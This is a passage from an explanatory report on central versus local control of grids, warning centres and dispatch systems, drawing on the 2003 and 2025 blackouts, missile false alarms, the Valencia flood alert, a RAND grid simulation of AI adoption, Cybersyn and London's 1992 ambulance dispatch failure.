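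The damage a bad rule can do also depends on what it controls. If the NCSC puts a harmless website on its list by mistake, public bodies temporarily lose access to one site, whereas a bad rule in the Windows kernel can stop everything on the computer. Microsoft and the security companies are working to move more security software out of the kernel, which would make it safer to release rules quickly. CrowdStrike said in 2024 that much of that work remained.

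Where customers can choose when to accept a rule, a hospital that waits an hour is safer from bad rules only because other customers go first. If every customer waits that hour, the rule will still be untested and the attacker will have gained an extra hour.

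## Should a power grid have one controller or many?

A power grid needs both central and local control. Someone has to monitor flows and failures across a wide area and be able to make several operators act together, because problems spread quickly. But some equipment also has to respond locally within seconds, whether or not the control room knows about the problem. Two large blackouts show what happens when one of these is missing. In 2003 many operators shared the North American grid, and those who most needed good information about its condition did not have it. In 2025 a single operator ran Spain's transmission grid, but too little of the equipment connected to it could hold the voltage down locally. Investigators did not list AI as a cause of either blackout.

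### Why one operator's trouble becomes its neighbour's

A grid stores very little electricity, so power plants have to produce it at the moment customers use it. The frequency of the alternating current rises when they produce too much and falls when they produce too little. The target is 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. Large deviations can damage turbines, so when the frequency drops too far, automatic switches disconnect blocks of customers to save the rest of the grid. Engineers call this load shedding.

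Operators also have little control over the route that electricity takes. As the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* explains, electricity spreads over every available path, and less of it takes the paths with higher impedance (opposition to alternating current). Suppose a plant sends 400 megawatts (MW) to a city over a direct line and a detour through a neighbour's grid. The detour has three times the impedance, so it carries 100 MW while the direct line carries 300. If the direct line fails, the neighbour's grid suddenly has to carry all 400, although its operator did nothing and may not know what happened.

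Operators follow the "N minus 1" rule, which requires the grid to survive the loss of its most important single line or plant. After such a loss, North American operators had at most 30 minutes to make the grid safe against the next one. In 2003, about 140 grid operators each balanced supply and demand in one area of the continent, and 18 regional coordinators watched over wider areas.

### The price of anarchy

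Dividing control of a grid among many decision makers can worsen the total result even if none of them makes a mistake. Theorists call this loss the price of anarchy, and usually measure it by comparing the best total result with the worst outcome in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice.

In a made-up example, 100 towns each need the same amount of power. A town can get it from a local plant for $100 or import it over a shared line. Congestion on the line costs each importer $1 for every town that imports. If 99 towns already import, the last one pays $100 either way, so all 100 may end up importing, at a total cost of $10,000. The cheapest arrangement has 50 towns importing at $50 each and 50 using local plants at $100 each, which costs $7,500. The price of anarchy is the ratio of these two totals, 10,000 / 7,500, or about 1.33.

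A central controller could save the extra third by telling 50 towns not to import. A congestion fee of $50 would do the same without giving anyone orders, because importing would stop being worthwhile once 50 towns did it. The price of anarchy also leaves out the possibility that the controller fails. So a high price of anarchy is a reason to coordinate, but not necessarily to put one controller in charge of everything.

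### 2003: many operators with a poor view

On 14 August 2003, a blackout that began in Ohio spread to eight US states and the Canadian province of Ontario and cut power to about 50 million people. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days. Estimates of the cost to the country range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

The alarm software at FirstEnergy, which ran the grid in northern Ohio, failed shortly after 14:14. Operators cannot watch every reading from a grid, so they rely on alarms to learn when a line has disconnected or a voltage is out of range. FirstEnergy's operators did not know that the alarms had stopped, and took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was fine.

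When the company's main server failed at 14:41, it passed all its programs to a backup computer, including the stalled alarm program, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Duplication cannot prevent this kind of common-cause failure. Engineers restarted the main server by 15:08 and thought they had solved the problem, but they did not check with the control room that the alarms were working. The control room first told them about the missing alarms at 15:42.

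By then FirstEnergy had lost three major lines, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. They were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency limits, but each touched a tree that the company had allowed to grow too tall. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines.

A neighbouring utility, American Electric Power, had noticed some of this and called FirstEnergy at 14:32 about a line between the two companies that had briefly disconnected. The FirstEnergy operator dismissed the report because his own screen showed no alarm for it.

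The regional coordinator, MISO, monitored 37 areas, including FirstEnergy's, and should have had a wider view of the grid. One of its main tools was a state estimator, a program that combines readings from across a grid into one consistent model. A second program used that model to test what would happen if particular lines or plants failed. The Task Force found that both were effectively out of service from 12:15 to 16:04.

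The first error occurred because the model treated a disconnected line as if it were working. An analyst corrected this and got good results by 13:07, but he had switched off the program's automatic five-minute schedule while he worked and forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch. Staff noticed at about 14:40, but the program then failed again because the Stuart–Atlanta line had disconnected at 14:02. That line was in the territory of another coordinator, PJM, and MISO did not receive its status automatically. At 15:09 a MISO operator wrongly said it was in service. Staff corrected the model only after a call to PJM at about 15:29. The tools returned to full automatic operation about two minutes before the failures began to cascade across the region.

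Investigators calculated that losing the Stuart–Atlanta line had no significant effect on flows or voltages in FirstEnergy's area. The loss mattered only because one wrong entry about the line stopped a model of a huge region from working. Today an AI model might infer from the surrounding readings that a line is out of service. It would still need data from neighbouring areas, and somebody would have to notice if it stopped running.

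MISO also lacked full authority over FirstEnergy because the company had not signed the agreement granting it, though the Task Force thought MISO should have issued orders anyway. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, investigators concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system in the Cleveland area. FirstEnergy did not know this was necessary, and MISO, which should have known, had no working model.

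All this is stronger evidence for a shared view of the grid than for a single controller. The blackout also spread into New York, even though one operator balanced the entire state.

The Task Force made 46 recommendations, the most important of which was to make reliability standards mandatory. Until then, the industry council, NERC, had relied on peer pressure and mutual self-interest. Congress provided for enforceable standards in 2005. Other recommendations called for better data exchange, better real-time tools and clearer authority for regional coordinators. The Task Force also wanted to protect operators from liability or retaliation if they cut customers off under approved guidelines, which would make it easier for local staff to act early. The recommendations mostly centralised rules and information, and left existing operators in control of the switches.

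### 2025: one operator with weak local control

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power. Some parts of Spain had no power for 16 hours. The blackout was Europe's first caused by excessive voltage.

Voltage depends on reactive power, the energy that electrical equipment repeatedly takes in to build up magnetic and electric fields and then gives back. Reactive power does no useful work, but producing it raises the voltage nearby and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, gives an approximate formula for how much can travel along a line:

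Q ≈ Vᵣ(Vₛ − Vᵣ) / X

Q is the reactive power, Vₛ and Vᵣ are the voltages at the sending and receiving ends, and X is the line's reactance, which is proportional to its length. Operators can allow only a small difference between the two voltages, so doubling the distance halves the reactive power they can send. A plant in northern Spain can do little about high voltage in the south, so voltage has to be controlled locally, however good the central control room is.

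Power and voltage on the grid started to oscillate half an hour before the collapse. Investigators traced one episode, at 12:03, to the controls of a renewable power plant. Another, at 12:19, was a familiar pattern in which generators in Spain and Portugal speed up while those in eastern Europe slow down, and then the reverse. The Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica, reconnected ten lines and reduced exports to France. These measures stopped the oscillations but left many lines carrying less power, and a lightly loaded line produces more reactive power than it absorbs. Staff had also disconnected some reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage was low during the oscillations.

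At 12:32 the oscillations had stopped and the voltage was within its limits. Then it began to climb. Large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW in 48 seconds. Spanish rules had most renewable plants absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage, so they also absorbed less of it just when the grid needed them to absorb more. Plants then started to disconnect:

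| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | Cascade under way |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects | Total blackout follows |

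Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage further and caused more plants to disconnect. Automatic load shedding, which engineers had designed for a shortage of generation, made this slightly worse because cutting off customers also removed equipment that was absorbing reactive power. Bialek reports that blocking the load shedding would not have saved the grid.

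### Would a better forecast have helped?

The two countries began to fall out of step with Europe 79 seconds after the voltage started to rise. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European transmission operators, states that about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Staff had to connect the rest by hand and did not have time. A warning at noon could have let them connect more reactors earlier or avoid disconnecting those already in use. They could also have called in another power plant sooner, as the one they did order to start was not ready in time.

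It is less clear whether a central model could have given that warning. pv magazine's *An uncomfortable truth* (2026) says research shows that the Spanish grid had measurable signs of stress. But according to Digital Substation, all of the operators' coordination calculations that morning showed the grid was safe under the N minus 1 rule. Distribution companies could not monitor small solar installations in real time, and many of these disconnected as the voltage rose. Even after months of work, the expert panel could not explain some of the larger disconnections. A model might well have flagged that the grid was weak that day, but it would have had trouble predicting this collapse from the available data.

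A warning is also of limited use without a way to act on it. Before the Iberian blackout, Red Eléctrica had identified renewable plants' lack of voltage control as a problem and was waiting for regulators to approve new rules, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026).

The evidence for better local control is stronger. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the panel found in simulations that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Portugal had similar conditions but required renewable plants larger than 1 MW to help control voltage, and no generators disconnected there until the Spanish cascade was well under way. The comparison is imperfect because Portugal also has a tighter voltage limit, but both differences concern how equipment responds locally. In France, about half the shunt reactors can connect automatically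 if the voltage rises quickly.

Uncoordinated local control can also make things worse. Many Spanish plants had protection set to disconnect them at lower voltages than the rules required, and some disconnected with no delay. Disconnecting protects a plant's own equipment but raises the voltage for everyone nearby. The 100 towns had a similar problem, but here the result was a blackout instead of a higher bill. Several conventional plants also failed to absorb as much reactive power as they should have, and Spain had no financial penalty for that. Red Eléctrica (2025) blamed such plants and said that its own reactors had worked correctly. It had an interest in that conclusion, and in April 2026 the Spanish regulator opened investigations into both Red Eléctrica and the power companies.

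Wider prediction would still have helped with the oscillations, because no single plant can fully observe an oscillation between Spain and eastern Europe. A model that tested each remedy before operators used it might also have shown that reconnecting ten lines would make the voltage harder to control. The panel recommended improving both local control, through automatic reactors and plants that respond to voltage by themselves, and wider monitoring, through more high-speed sensors, better data exchange and a live view of reactive power reserves. This is a practical answer to Perrow's worry that a complex, fast-moving system needs central and local control at once. The two can coexist if local devices control the voltage under common rules and a central controller monitors for problems that cross regions.

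### When some operators have AI and others don't

Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, describe the RAND simulation in which a grid's performance declined as AI spread among its operators. The simulation has two kinds of operator. Generators decide how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which buy power for groups of customers, decide how much to use. Each wants to maximise its own payoff. In simplified form, with M as the gap between total demand (including losses on the lines) and total generation, the payoffs are:

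generator: −(cost of generating) − λ|M|

aggregator: (benefit of using power) − λ|M|

The score for the whole grid is the sum of the benefits, minus the costs and minus λ|M|, where M is the mismatch between supply and demand. Because λ is large, a mismatch harms everyone heavily.

At each step, the program picks one operator at random to reconsider its choice. Communication faults also cut off some operators at random, and an operator who is cut off has to keep its old choice. Otherwise it chooses action a, with payoff u(a), with probability

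Pr(a) = exp[T·u(a)] / Σ exp[T·u(a′)]

where the sum covers every action a′ that the operator considers. The setting T controls how reliably it picks the best one. If T times the difference between two payoffs is 3, the operator is about 20 times as likely to choose the better action, but it will sometimes choose the worse one.

Operators with AI could consider every possible action, while those without it could consider only actions close to their last choice. The researchers set this limit because they assumed that people can't evaluate every option and prefer to avoid large changes. They gave AI to 1, 3, 6, 10 or 12 operators of each kind, and in other arrangements to six generators only or six aggregators only. They ran each arrangement 50 times, with 1,000 steps per run.

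With one adopter of each kind, the grid improved slowly towards its best state, a score near zero. With a few more, it got there quickly and stayed fairly stable. (The paper's text gives the number as six of each kind, but its figure labels indicate three.) With larger numbers, the grid improved faster still, but more of the runs later dropped towards a much worse state, with a score of about −4.5 million. That state was also stable, and in the baseline runs no grid that settled there returned to the best state.

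This happens because an operator with AI occasionally makes a mistake, and nothing limits how large the mistake can be. If a generator without AI makes a mistake, its output changes only a little, and the next few operators can easily make up for it. If a generator with AI suddenly cuts its output to almost nothing, the others may be unable to compensate, either because they are already near their limits or because the next operator to move is an aggregator when the grid needs a generator. Another operator with AI may also make a large mistake before anyone has corrected the first.

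When more operators adopt AI, there are more chances for a disastrous choice. Suppose one in 1,000 choices by an operator with AI is disastrous. If such operators make 100 of the 1,000 choices in a run, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10%. If they make 800, it is about 55%.

The researchers also tried limiting AI operators to actions near their last choice while leaving their other advantages in place. The grid then settled at a score of about −970,000, far better than −4.5 million but much worse than the average of roughly −15,000 it reached with few adopters. Tapia and colleagues think a wider limit might do better, which seems likely because a limit that is too tight also stops operators from making large corrections. Other advantages of AI, such as faster decisions or more reliable communications, did not cause the same decline when the researchers tested them separately.

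In the simulation, having AI mostly means being free to choose any action. Every operator had that freedom in the original model, which Wang and colleagues published in 2020, and the RAND researchers then restricted the operators without AI. A real AI tool might consider every action and also be much better at avoiding terrible ones, which would reduce the danger. But the result should also apply to simple software without AI if it can make large changes without a limit.

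The researchers also could not fully reproduce the original model's results. Their version had a best state near zero that the original did not report, and they were unsure whether the difference came from the starting conditions, the settings or something else. They tested one algorithm and expect that some others might perform better. The simulated grid had no lines that could overload and no way for one failure to set off another, so it could not have produced a blackout like the one in 2003. The study is reasonable evidence that tests with a few adopters can miss a problem that appears with many, but it does not show how many would be too many on a real grid.

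### Getting out of a bad state

Tapia and colleagues suggest that the gap between the two states may be the price of anarchy, and that a central authority might close it by getting several operators to change at once. They did not simulate this, but the payoffs show why it could work. Suppose supply and demand match at too low a level. One more megawatt would be worth $50 to an aggregator and cost a generator $30 to produce, while the penalty λ is $1,000 for each megawatt of mismatch. If only the aggregator adds a megawatt of use, it gains $50 and loses $1,000. If only the generator adds a megawatt of output, it loses $1,030. If both do so together, supply still matches demand and the grid gains $20. Neither will act first, so the grid stays at the lower level until someone coordinates them.

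A coordinator of this kind needs to know when the grid is stuck and to have the authority to make several operators act together. It doesn't need to own the plants or make their everyday decisions. Real grids usually have someone with part of that authority already. A control room can order a plant to change its output, and markets match buyers with sellers before the electricity flows. In the simulation, the central body only told operators when it was their turn to choose.

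The researchers mainly recommend limiting what AI can do, through human oversight or by using it only in parts of the grid where a bad decision would do little damage. Swissgrid's automatic balancing tool is already fairly limited, because it can only choose among offers that power companies have made. The simulation suggests that such limits matter more as more operators adopt these tools, and a regulator who approves each tool separately could easily overlook this.

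## What do false and late alarms from central warning centres show?

A grid operator makes decisions all day, but a centre that watches for missile attacks or flash floods may go years without one occurring. Its staff therefore see far more false alarms than true ones, even with excellent equipment.

### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Suppose an event occurs in 1 of every 100,000 checks. A detector catches 99% of events and wrongly gives an alarm in 0.1% of the other checks. In 10 million checks there are 100 events, of which the detector catches 99, but it also gives about 10,000 false alarms. The share of its alarms that are real is

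99 / (99 + 10,000) ≈ 1%

Now suppose the centre acts only if a second detector of the same quality also gives an alarm, and the two make their errors independently. Together they catch 0.99² of the events, or 98. They both give a false alarm in only 0.001² of the other checks, which is about 10 times, so the share of real alarms becomes

98 / (98 + 10) ≈ 91%

The price is one more missed event in every 100, which is usually a bargain.

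Shared data can destroy this gain. If 10% of each detector's false alarms come from faults in data that both use, about 1,000 false alarms pass the second check, and only 9% of the alarms that pass are real. If 1% of the false alarms have a shared cause, 47% of those that pass are real. If the detectors always make the same mistakes, the figure falls back to 1%. Two AI models that read the same feed are a poor check on each other, especially as researchers have found correlations of about 0.7 between the errors of AI forecasters. A sensor that measures something physically different is a much better check.

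In each of the four cases below, none of which involved AI, a centre had to decide whether to believe an alarm and how to respond.

### American missile warnings in 1979 and 1980

NORAD, a joint command of the United States and Canada, watched for attacks on North America from inside a mountain in Colorado. Its satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine, and its ground radars tracked the missile itself. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes this cross-check between two physical signals as a critical feature of the design. Some sensors also sent their data directly to other command posts, including those of the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers.

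Officers at these posts discussed suspicious signals in conference calls. From January 1979 to June 1980 they held 3,703 routine calls and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four alarms led to a "threat assessment conference", which brought in more senior people. None led to a "missile attack conference", which would have included the president. Two of the four alarms came from real objects, a falling rocket body and a Soviet training launch. The other two came from NORAD's computers.

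On 9 November 1979 a simulated mass attack, meant for testing, appeared on NORAD's live displays and went automatically to the other posts. Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to the White House. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Brown wrote that officers took less than six minutes to establish that the alarm was false, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD's assessment came after eight minutes.

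By then ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, the latter without the president, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but its superiors refused for lack of funds. After the false alarm it got a separate test facility, which cost $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

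The next failure began in the link between NORAD and the other posts. To check its lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. In mid-1980 a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. Early on 3 June, SAC's screens showed two missiles and then 200. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) records that SAC told its bomber crews to start their engines within two minutes. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and showed no attack, and its staff could not see what their computer was sending to the other posts.

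Officers soon suspected an error, because the sensors had detected nothing and different posts had different numbers on their screens. It still took 33 minutes to end the alert. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But calling one automatically set off other precautions, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

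Three days later the fault returned, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD had installed a program to catch a repeat, but it failed.

NORAD then changed the format of its test messages, added a display of outgoing warnings and required its commander to release them. According to a Pacific Command history in the National Security Archive, the Joint Chiefs of Staff also ordered forces not to move on computer-generated warnings unless data directly from the sensors confirmed the threat. The order restored the independent check, because a fault in NORAD's computers could no longer cause forces to move by itself.

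Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had caught the computer's errors and starting an engine is easy to reverse. GAO later told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The political scientist Scott Sagan objected that the same error could have been more dangerous during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. His objection is strong because the officers relied on the sensors showing no launches. Soviet submarines had launched four training missiles less than three months before the June alarms. If they had launched them on 3 June, the sensors would have shown real launches while SAC's screens showed 200.

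False alarms can also weaken the response to a real attack. Brown worried that people would learn to ignore the warnings. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether staff busy tracing bad data would have recognised a real attack that followed it. They advised keeping the job of deciding whether an attack was under way separate from responding to it, though they admitted the question had received little formal study.

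### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the early-warning bunker that received the reports. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) explain in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that relations with the West were very tense at the time. A computer had classified the signals as launches and automatically sent the alarm up the chain of command. Petrov told his superiors that he believed the alarm was false.

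He gave three reasons, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. He thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual. Only the radar was an independent check, and it could not have detected missiles until some minutes after launch. The other two were judgments about how likely such an attack was and how often the detector was wrong, which are the quantities used in the base-rate calculation. He avoided automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much.

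The record supports a more modest claim than the popular account, repeated in the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*, that his decision prevented a mistaken nuclear attack on the United States and its allies. Petrov could neither launch missiles nor stop the alarm from reaching his superiors. At least three higher levels of command would have assessed it, and only the top leadership could decide to act. Soviet forces were also organised mainly to survive an attack and then retaliate. The leadership could have responded to a satellite warning with a preliminary command that made a launch possible, but the launch itself would have had to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

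The Soviet Union therefore probably would not have launched its missiles even if Petrov had believed the alarm. Still, nobody knows how his superiors would have reacted in such a tense month if he had confirmed it, and he did not know either. He deserves credit for a good decision under pressure, but he was not the system's only safeguard.

Less is known about how the Soviet military responded afterwards, apart from a stern conversation between the defence minister and the system's chief designer. During the 1980s the Soviet Union also developed Perimeter, a partly automatic retaliation system. According to the National Security Archive, its launch conditions included nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership, so it did not rely on satellite warnings alone.

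### Hawaii's missile alert of 2018

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, people throughout Hawaii received an alert to take shelter from an incoming ballistic missile. It ended with "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". There was no missile; the state's emergency management agency had been running a drill.

According to the FCC, the US communications regulator, the night supervisor had decided to hold the exercise without notice during the shift change to help train the day staff. An official told the Senate Commerce Committee that the day supervisor misunderstood the plan and was not in the room. One officer did not hear or understand that the message announcing an attack was part of an exercise. He had no sensor data showing a missile, but he believed the threat was real and sent the alert.

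The agency's procedures allowed one person to send an alert without asking anybody. According to the testimony, a second sign-off would have prevented the false alert because nobody else on duty thought the attack was real. That is convincing for this case, but a second person is not always an independent check. A colleague who had also missed the words that identified the drill might have approved the alert.

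Staff at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency realised very quickly that their missile alert was a mistake. However, they took 13 minutes to announce this on social media and 38 minutes to send a correction through the alert system, according to Benton's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, so the correction came too late to help most people who had taken the warning seriously. The agency had a ready-made message for an attack but none for a false alarm, according to the Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. report blames Hawaii missile scare on human error, poor safeguards*.

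A state investigation into Hawaii's false alert blamed poor management controls and software design as well as human factors, according to NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*. Hawaii worked with its supplier on new software safeguards and said it had adopted, or was adopting, all the FCC's recommendations.

Both this alert and the American one of November 1979 began with a test that was not separated well enough from the live system. NORAD's warning went to other command posts, whose staff could compare it with their own data before doing anything irreversible. In Hawaii, the alert went straight to the public, so nobody could catch the officer's mistake before it caused panic.

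### The late flood alert in Valencia

On 29 October 2024, floods killed 233 people in the Spanish province of Valencia. The regional government could warn every phone in the area through a system called ES-Alert, but did not do so until 20:11. Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, the judge investigating the response, has reconstructed much of what happened:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:36 | The national weather agency issues a red warning |
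| 15:00 | The region calls a meeting of its emergency coordination centre for 17:00 |
| About 17:20 | The deputy head of emergencies, Jorge Suárez, proposes a phone alert |
| 17:45 | Suárez reads out a draft telling people to move to higher places |
| 18:00 | The minister in charge suspends the meeting to consider the options |
| 18:38 | A technician emails a new draft telling people to stay at home |
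| 19:08 | Officials change the instruction to "avoid travel" |
| 20:11 | The alert goes out |

The first two times come from *Judge Says Late Cecopi Cost Lives* (Particle.news). Most of the others come from *¿Qué pasó con el Es_Alert?* (Ferrer, 2026), an account of one of the judge's orders.

The regional minister, Salomé Pradas, was the highest authority in the emergency services. She needed no approval from the national government, according to El Periódico's *La jueza de la dana cerca a Pradas* (2026). There was no technical obstacle either, since a technician working from home cancelled one message, wrote another and sent the final one in 2 minutes and 36 seconds.

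The judge attributes the delay to decision-making paralysis. Pradas doubted that she could legally tell people to stay at home, although Suárez assured her that she could. Officials also debated the spelling of "Valencia", though they say this took only a few minutes. Pradas maintains that the message was entirely the technicians' responsibility, but the judge cites a video in which she discusses its wording.

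The centre had plenty of independent evidence. Thousands of emergency calls came in, and mayors reported flooding. At about 18:45 a military commander told Suárez that the overflowing Poyo ravine had trapped one of his units, according to Levante-EMV's *La jueza de la dana constata que el Cecopi conoció las inundaciones* (2026).

The base-rate calculation helps explain why the centre did not need to wait. An alarm from the detector in that example multiplies the odds of an event by 0.99/0.001, or 990. If the odds start at 1 to 100,000, even two independent alarms leave a 9% chance that nothing is wrong. But if a red weather warning has already raised the chance of a serious flood to 1 in 10, or odds of 1 to 9, one alarm raises it to 99%. A phone call from a frightened resident is less reliable than this detector, but the centre received thousands of calls.

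These findings come from a criminal investigation, not a verdict, and parts of the timeline are disputed. Several witnesses said that nobody at the meeting mentioned the Poyo ravine. Ara's *The technician who validated the DANA alert* reports that regional staff received a warning about the overflow and did not pass it on to the centre. According to Particle.news' *Valencia Flood Probe Intensifies After Judge Says Deaths Were Avoidable*, a former head of emergencies testified that he urged Pradas at about 14:00 to declare a higher level of emergency, but that nobody discussed the phone alert until around 19:00. On his account, the alert still went out more than an hour after that discussion began.

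Local officials acted sooner but with less information. The mayor of Catarroja, one of the flooded towns, told the judge that her council had activated its emergency plan three days before the flood. On the day itself, the council cancelled classes at midday, and local police watched the ravine. At about 18:00 they reported that it was starting to overflow, and the town began warning residents and rescuing people. Nobody from the regional emergency services asked her about the ravine, according to Europa Press' *La alcaldesa de Catarroja tacha de inútil el ES-Alert del 29O*. She called the 20:11 alert useless because the shopping area was already under water.

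Catarroja's police were the people on the spot in Hayek's sense, and they had good information, but they could not tell how much water was coming from further inland. A central warning could have helped most where it was not raining, because people there had little reason to expect a flood. The judge found that the alert, when it came, failed to convey the danger, especially in those places.

The region's later record is mixed. On 28 September 2025 it sent an alert before a storm arrived, shortly after the weather agency's red warning, according to Ara's *The DANA judge wants to compare the last ES-Alert shipment* (2025). In September 2026 victims' groups complained of another delay when an alert came at 22:08, after streets had flooded and the airport had closed (Cerrada, *Las víctimas de la DANA estallan por la "tardanza" del ES-Alert*, 2026). In October the judge found that Pradas and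 her former deputy, Emilio Argüeso, could have prevented deaths in 2024 by carrying out their duties, according to El Plural's *La jueza de la DANA señala a Pradas y Argüeso* (2026). Both remain under investigation.

### Acting too easily and acting too late

One officer in Hawaii could alert the whole state by mistake, while staff in Valencia who wanted to send a correct warning had to wait for a minister who was unsure of her own powers. A rule requiring a second signature would have prevented Hawaii's false alert but could have delayed Valencia's warning further.

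How sure a centre should be depends on what it is about to do. If p is the probability that the event is real, B the harm that a correct alarm prevents and C the harm that a false one causes, sending the alarm is worthwhile when

p > C / (B + C)

If a correct flood alert prevents 100 times as much harm as a false one causes, the centre should send it even when the chance of a flood is only about 1%. Launching nuclear missiles by mistake would be so harmful that 91% certainty would be far from enough to justify a launch. Strategic Air Command followed roughly this logic in 1980, when its crews started their engines on doubtful evidence but did not take off. But frequent false alarms increase the harm each one causes, because people who have taken shelter several times for nothing may ignore the next warning.

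Permission to act quickly does not help if the prediction is wrong. Google's earthquake system could send alerts without anyone's approval in Türkiye in 2023, but millions of people did not get its strongest alert because it underestimated the magnitude. In Valencia, the problem for much of the evening was slow action rather than poor prediction. With a better forecast, Catarroja's mayor could have known how much water was coming, and the regional officials might have met before 17:00. A better forecast would probably have made less difference once they were discussing what the alert should say, because they already had enough evidence to send one.

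## What happened when dispatch, industry and air traffic were run from one centre?

Unlike most warning centres, a dispatch centre or an air traffic network is busy all day, and people notice within minutes if it stops. Governments have tried several times to run such services from one centre. When an attempt failed, investigators often blamed haste and poor purchasing, which can ruin a local project too. One way to separate the effects of centralisation from those causes is to ask whether the same mistake would have done much less damage in separate local systems. AI did not cause any of the failures below.

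### Chile's factories and the telex network

After Salvador Allende became president of Chile in 1970, his government took over so many companies that it struggled to find people to run them. In 1971 Fernando Flores, an official at the state development agency, asked the British consultant Stafford Beer to design a way of managing them together. The result was Project Cybersyn. Its main historian is Eden Medina, who wrote *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011).

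Chile had few computers, so Beer's team connected the factories to Santiago by telex, a network of machines that send typed messages over wires. Each factory reported a few daily figures, such as output, stock of raw materials and the share of workers absent. In Santiago, a program called Cyberstride used Bayesian statistics to estimate whether an unusual figure was a one-off, the start of a trend or a lasting change.

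Suppose a factory normally makes 100 tonnes a day, with a standard deviation of 5, and one day reports 85. If one-off dips are four times as common as lasting falls to that level, the odds of a lasting fall are 1 to 4. The next day the factory reports 86. That figure is about 49 times as likely if output has settled around 85 as if it has returned to around 100, so the odds of a lasting fall rise to about 12 to 1.

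Beer wanted the alert to go to the factory first. It would move up to the managers of the factory's industry, and then to the development agency, only if the factory failed to solve the problem within an agreed time. This partly answers Hayek's objection that a centre cannot know local circumstances, because the centre only had to know that a factory had a problem it could not solve. Beer's team also built an operations room with seven chairs, but it remained a prototype.

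The main test came in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike and shopkeepers and professionals joined them. The government used the telex network to locate food, fuel and working trucks and to direct deliveries. According to Medina, the network carried about 2,000 messages a day. The forecasting software played little part. Officials benefited mostly from a shared view of shortages, which people then acted on. The network helped the government hold out, but the strike ended only after Allende brought military officers into his cabinet in November.

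Medina reports that by May 1973 Cybersyn had reached about a quarter of the nationalised companies, which together earned more than half of the sector's revenue. The military coup that September ended the project. It therefore never ran at full scale for long enough to show whether it improved production, and its end is not evidence for or against its design.

People still disagree about whether Cybersyn centralised power. A British newspaper reported in January 1973 that a computer was running Chile, and critics saw a tool for controlling workers. Beer replied that he had designed the system to protect the factories' freedom. Medina's account supports him on what he intended, but less on what happened in practice. The engineers who modelled the factories dealt mostly with managers, although the government had promised workers a larger role. Medina also argues that the design alone could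 not guarantee autonomy, because a different government could have used the same network for tighter control. The waiting period before an alert moved to a higher level was only a rule, so whoever ran the centre could have removed it.

### London's ambulances in 1992

The London Ambulance Service used to record emergency calls on paper forms, which a conveyor belt carried to staff in three divisions, each covering part of the city. Staff sometimes lost forms or sent two ambulances to one emergency. A new computer system was meant to record each call, track every ambulance and choose the nearest one available. It cost £1.5 million, and the health secretary, Virginia Bottomley, told Parliament that it could greatly improve the service (Hansard, 1992).

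On 26 October 1992 the London ambulance service switched the whole city to its new dispatch system at once and merged its three divisions. According to The Independent, over the next 48 hours some calls disappeared, others were picked up by an answering machine, and some ambulances took several hours to arrive. A second failure within ten days forced staff back to pen and paper.

The *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (South West Thames Regional Health Authority, 1993) found that in the first failure the computer had mostly done what its designers intended. But the design depended on nearly perfect information about where each ambulance was and what it was doing. When crews pressed the wrong button or a radio message got lost, the system chose the wrong ambulance and produced error messages for staff to sort out. Staff fell behind, the records got worse, and people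 who were still waiting called again.

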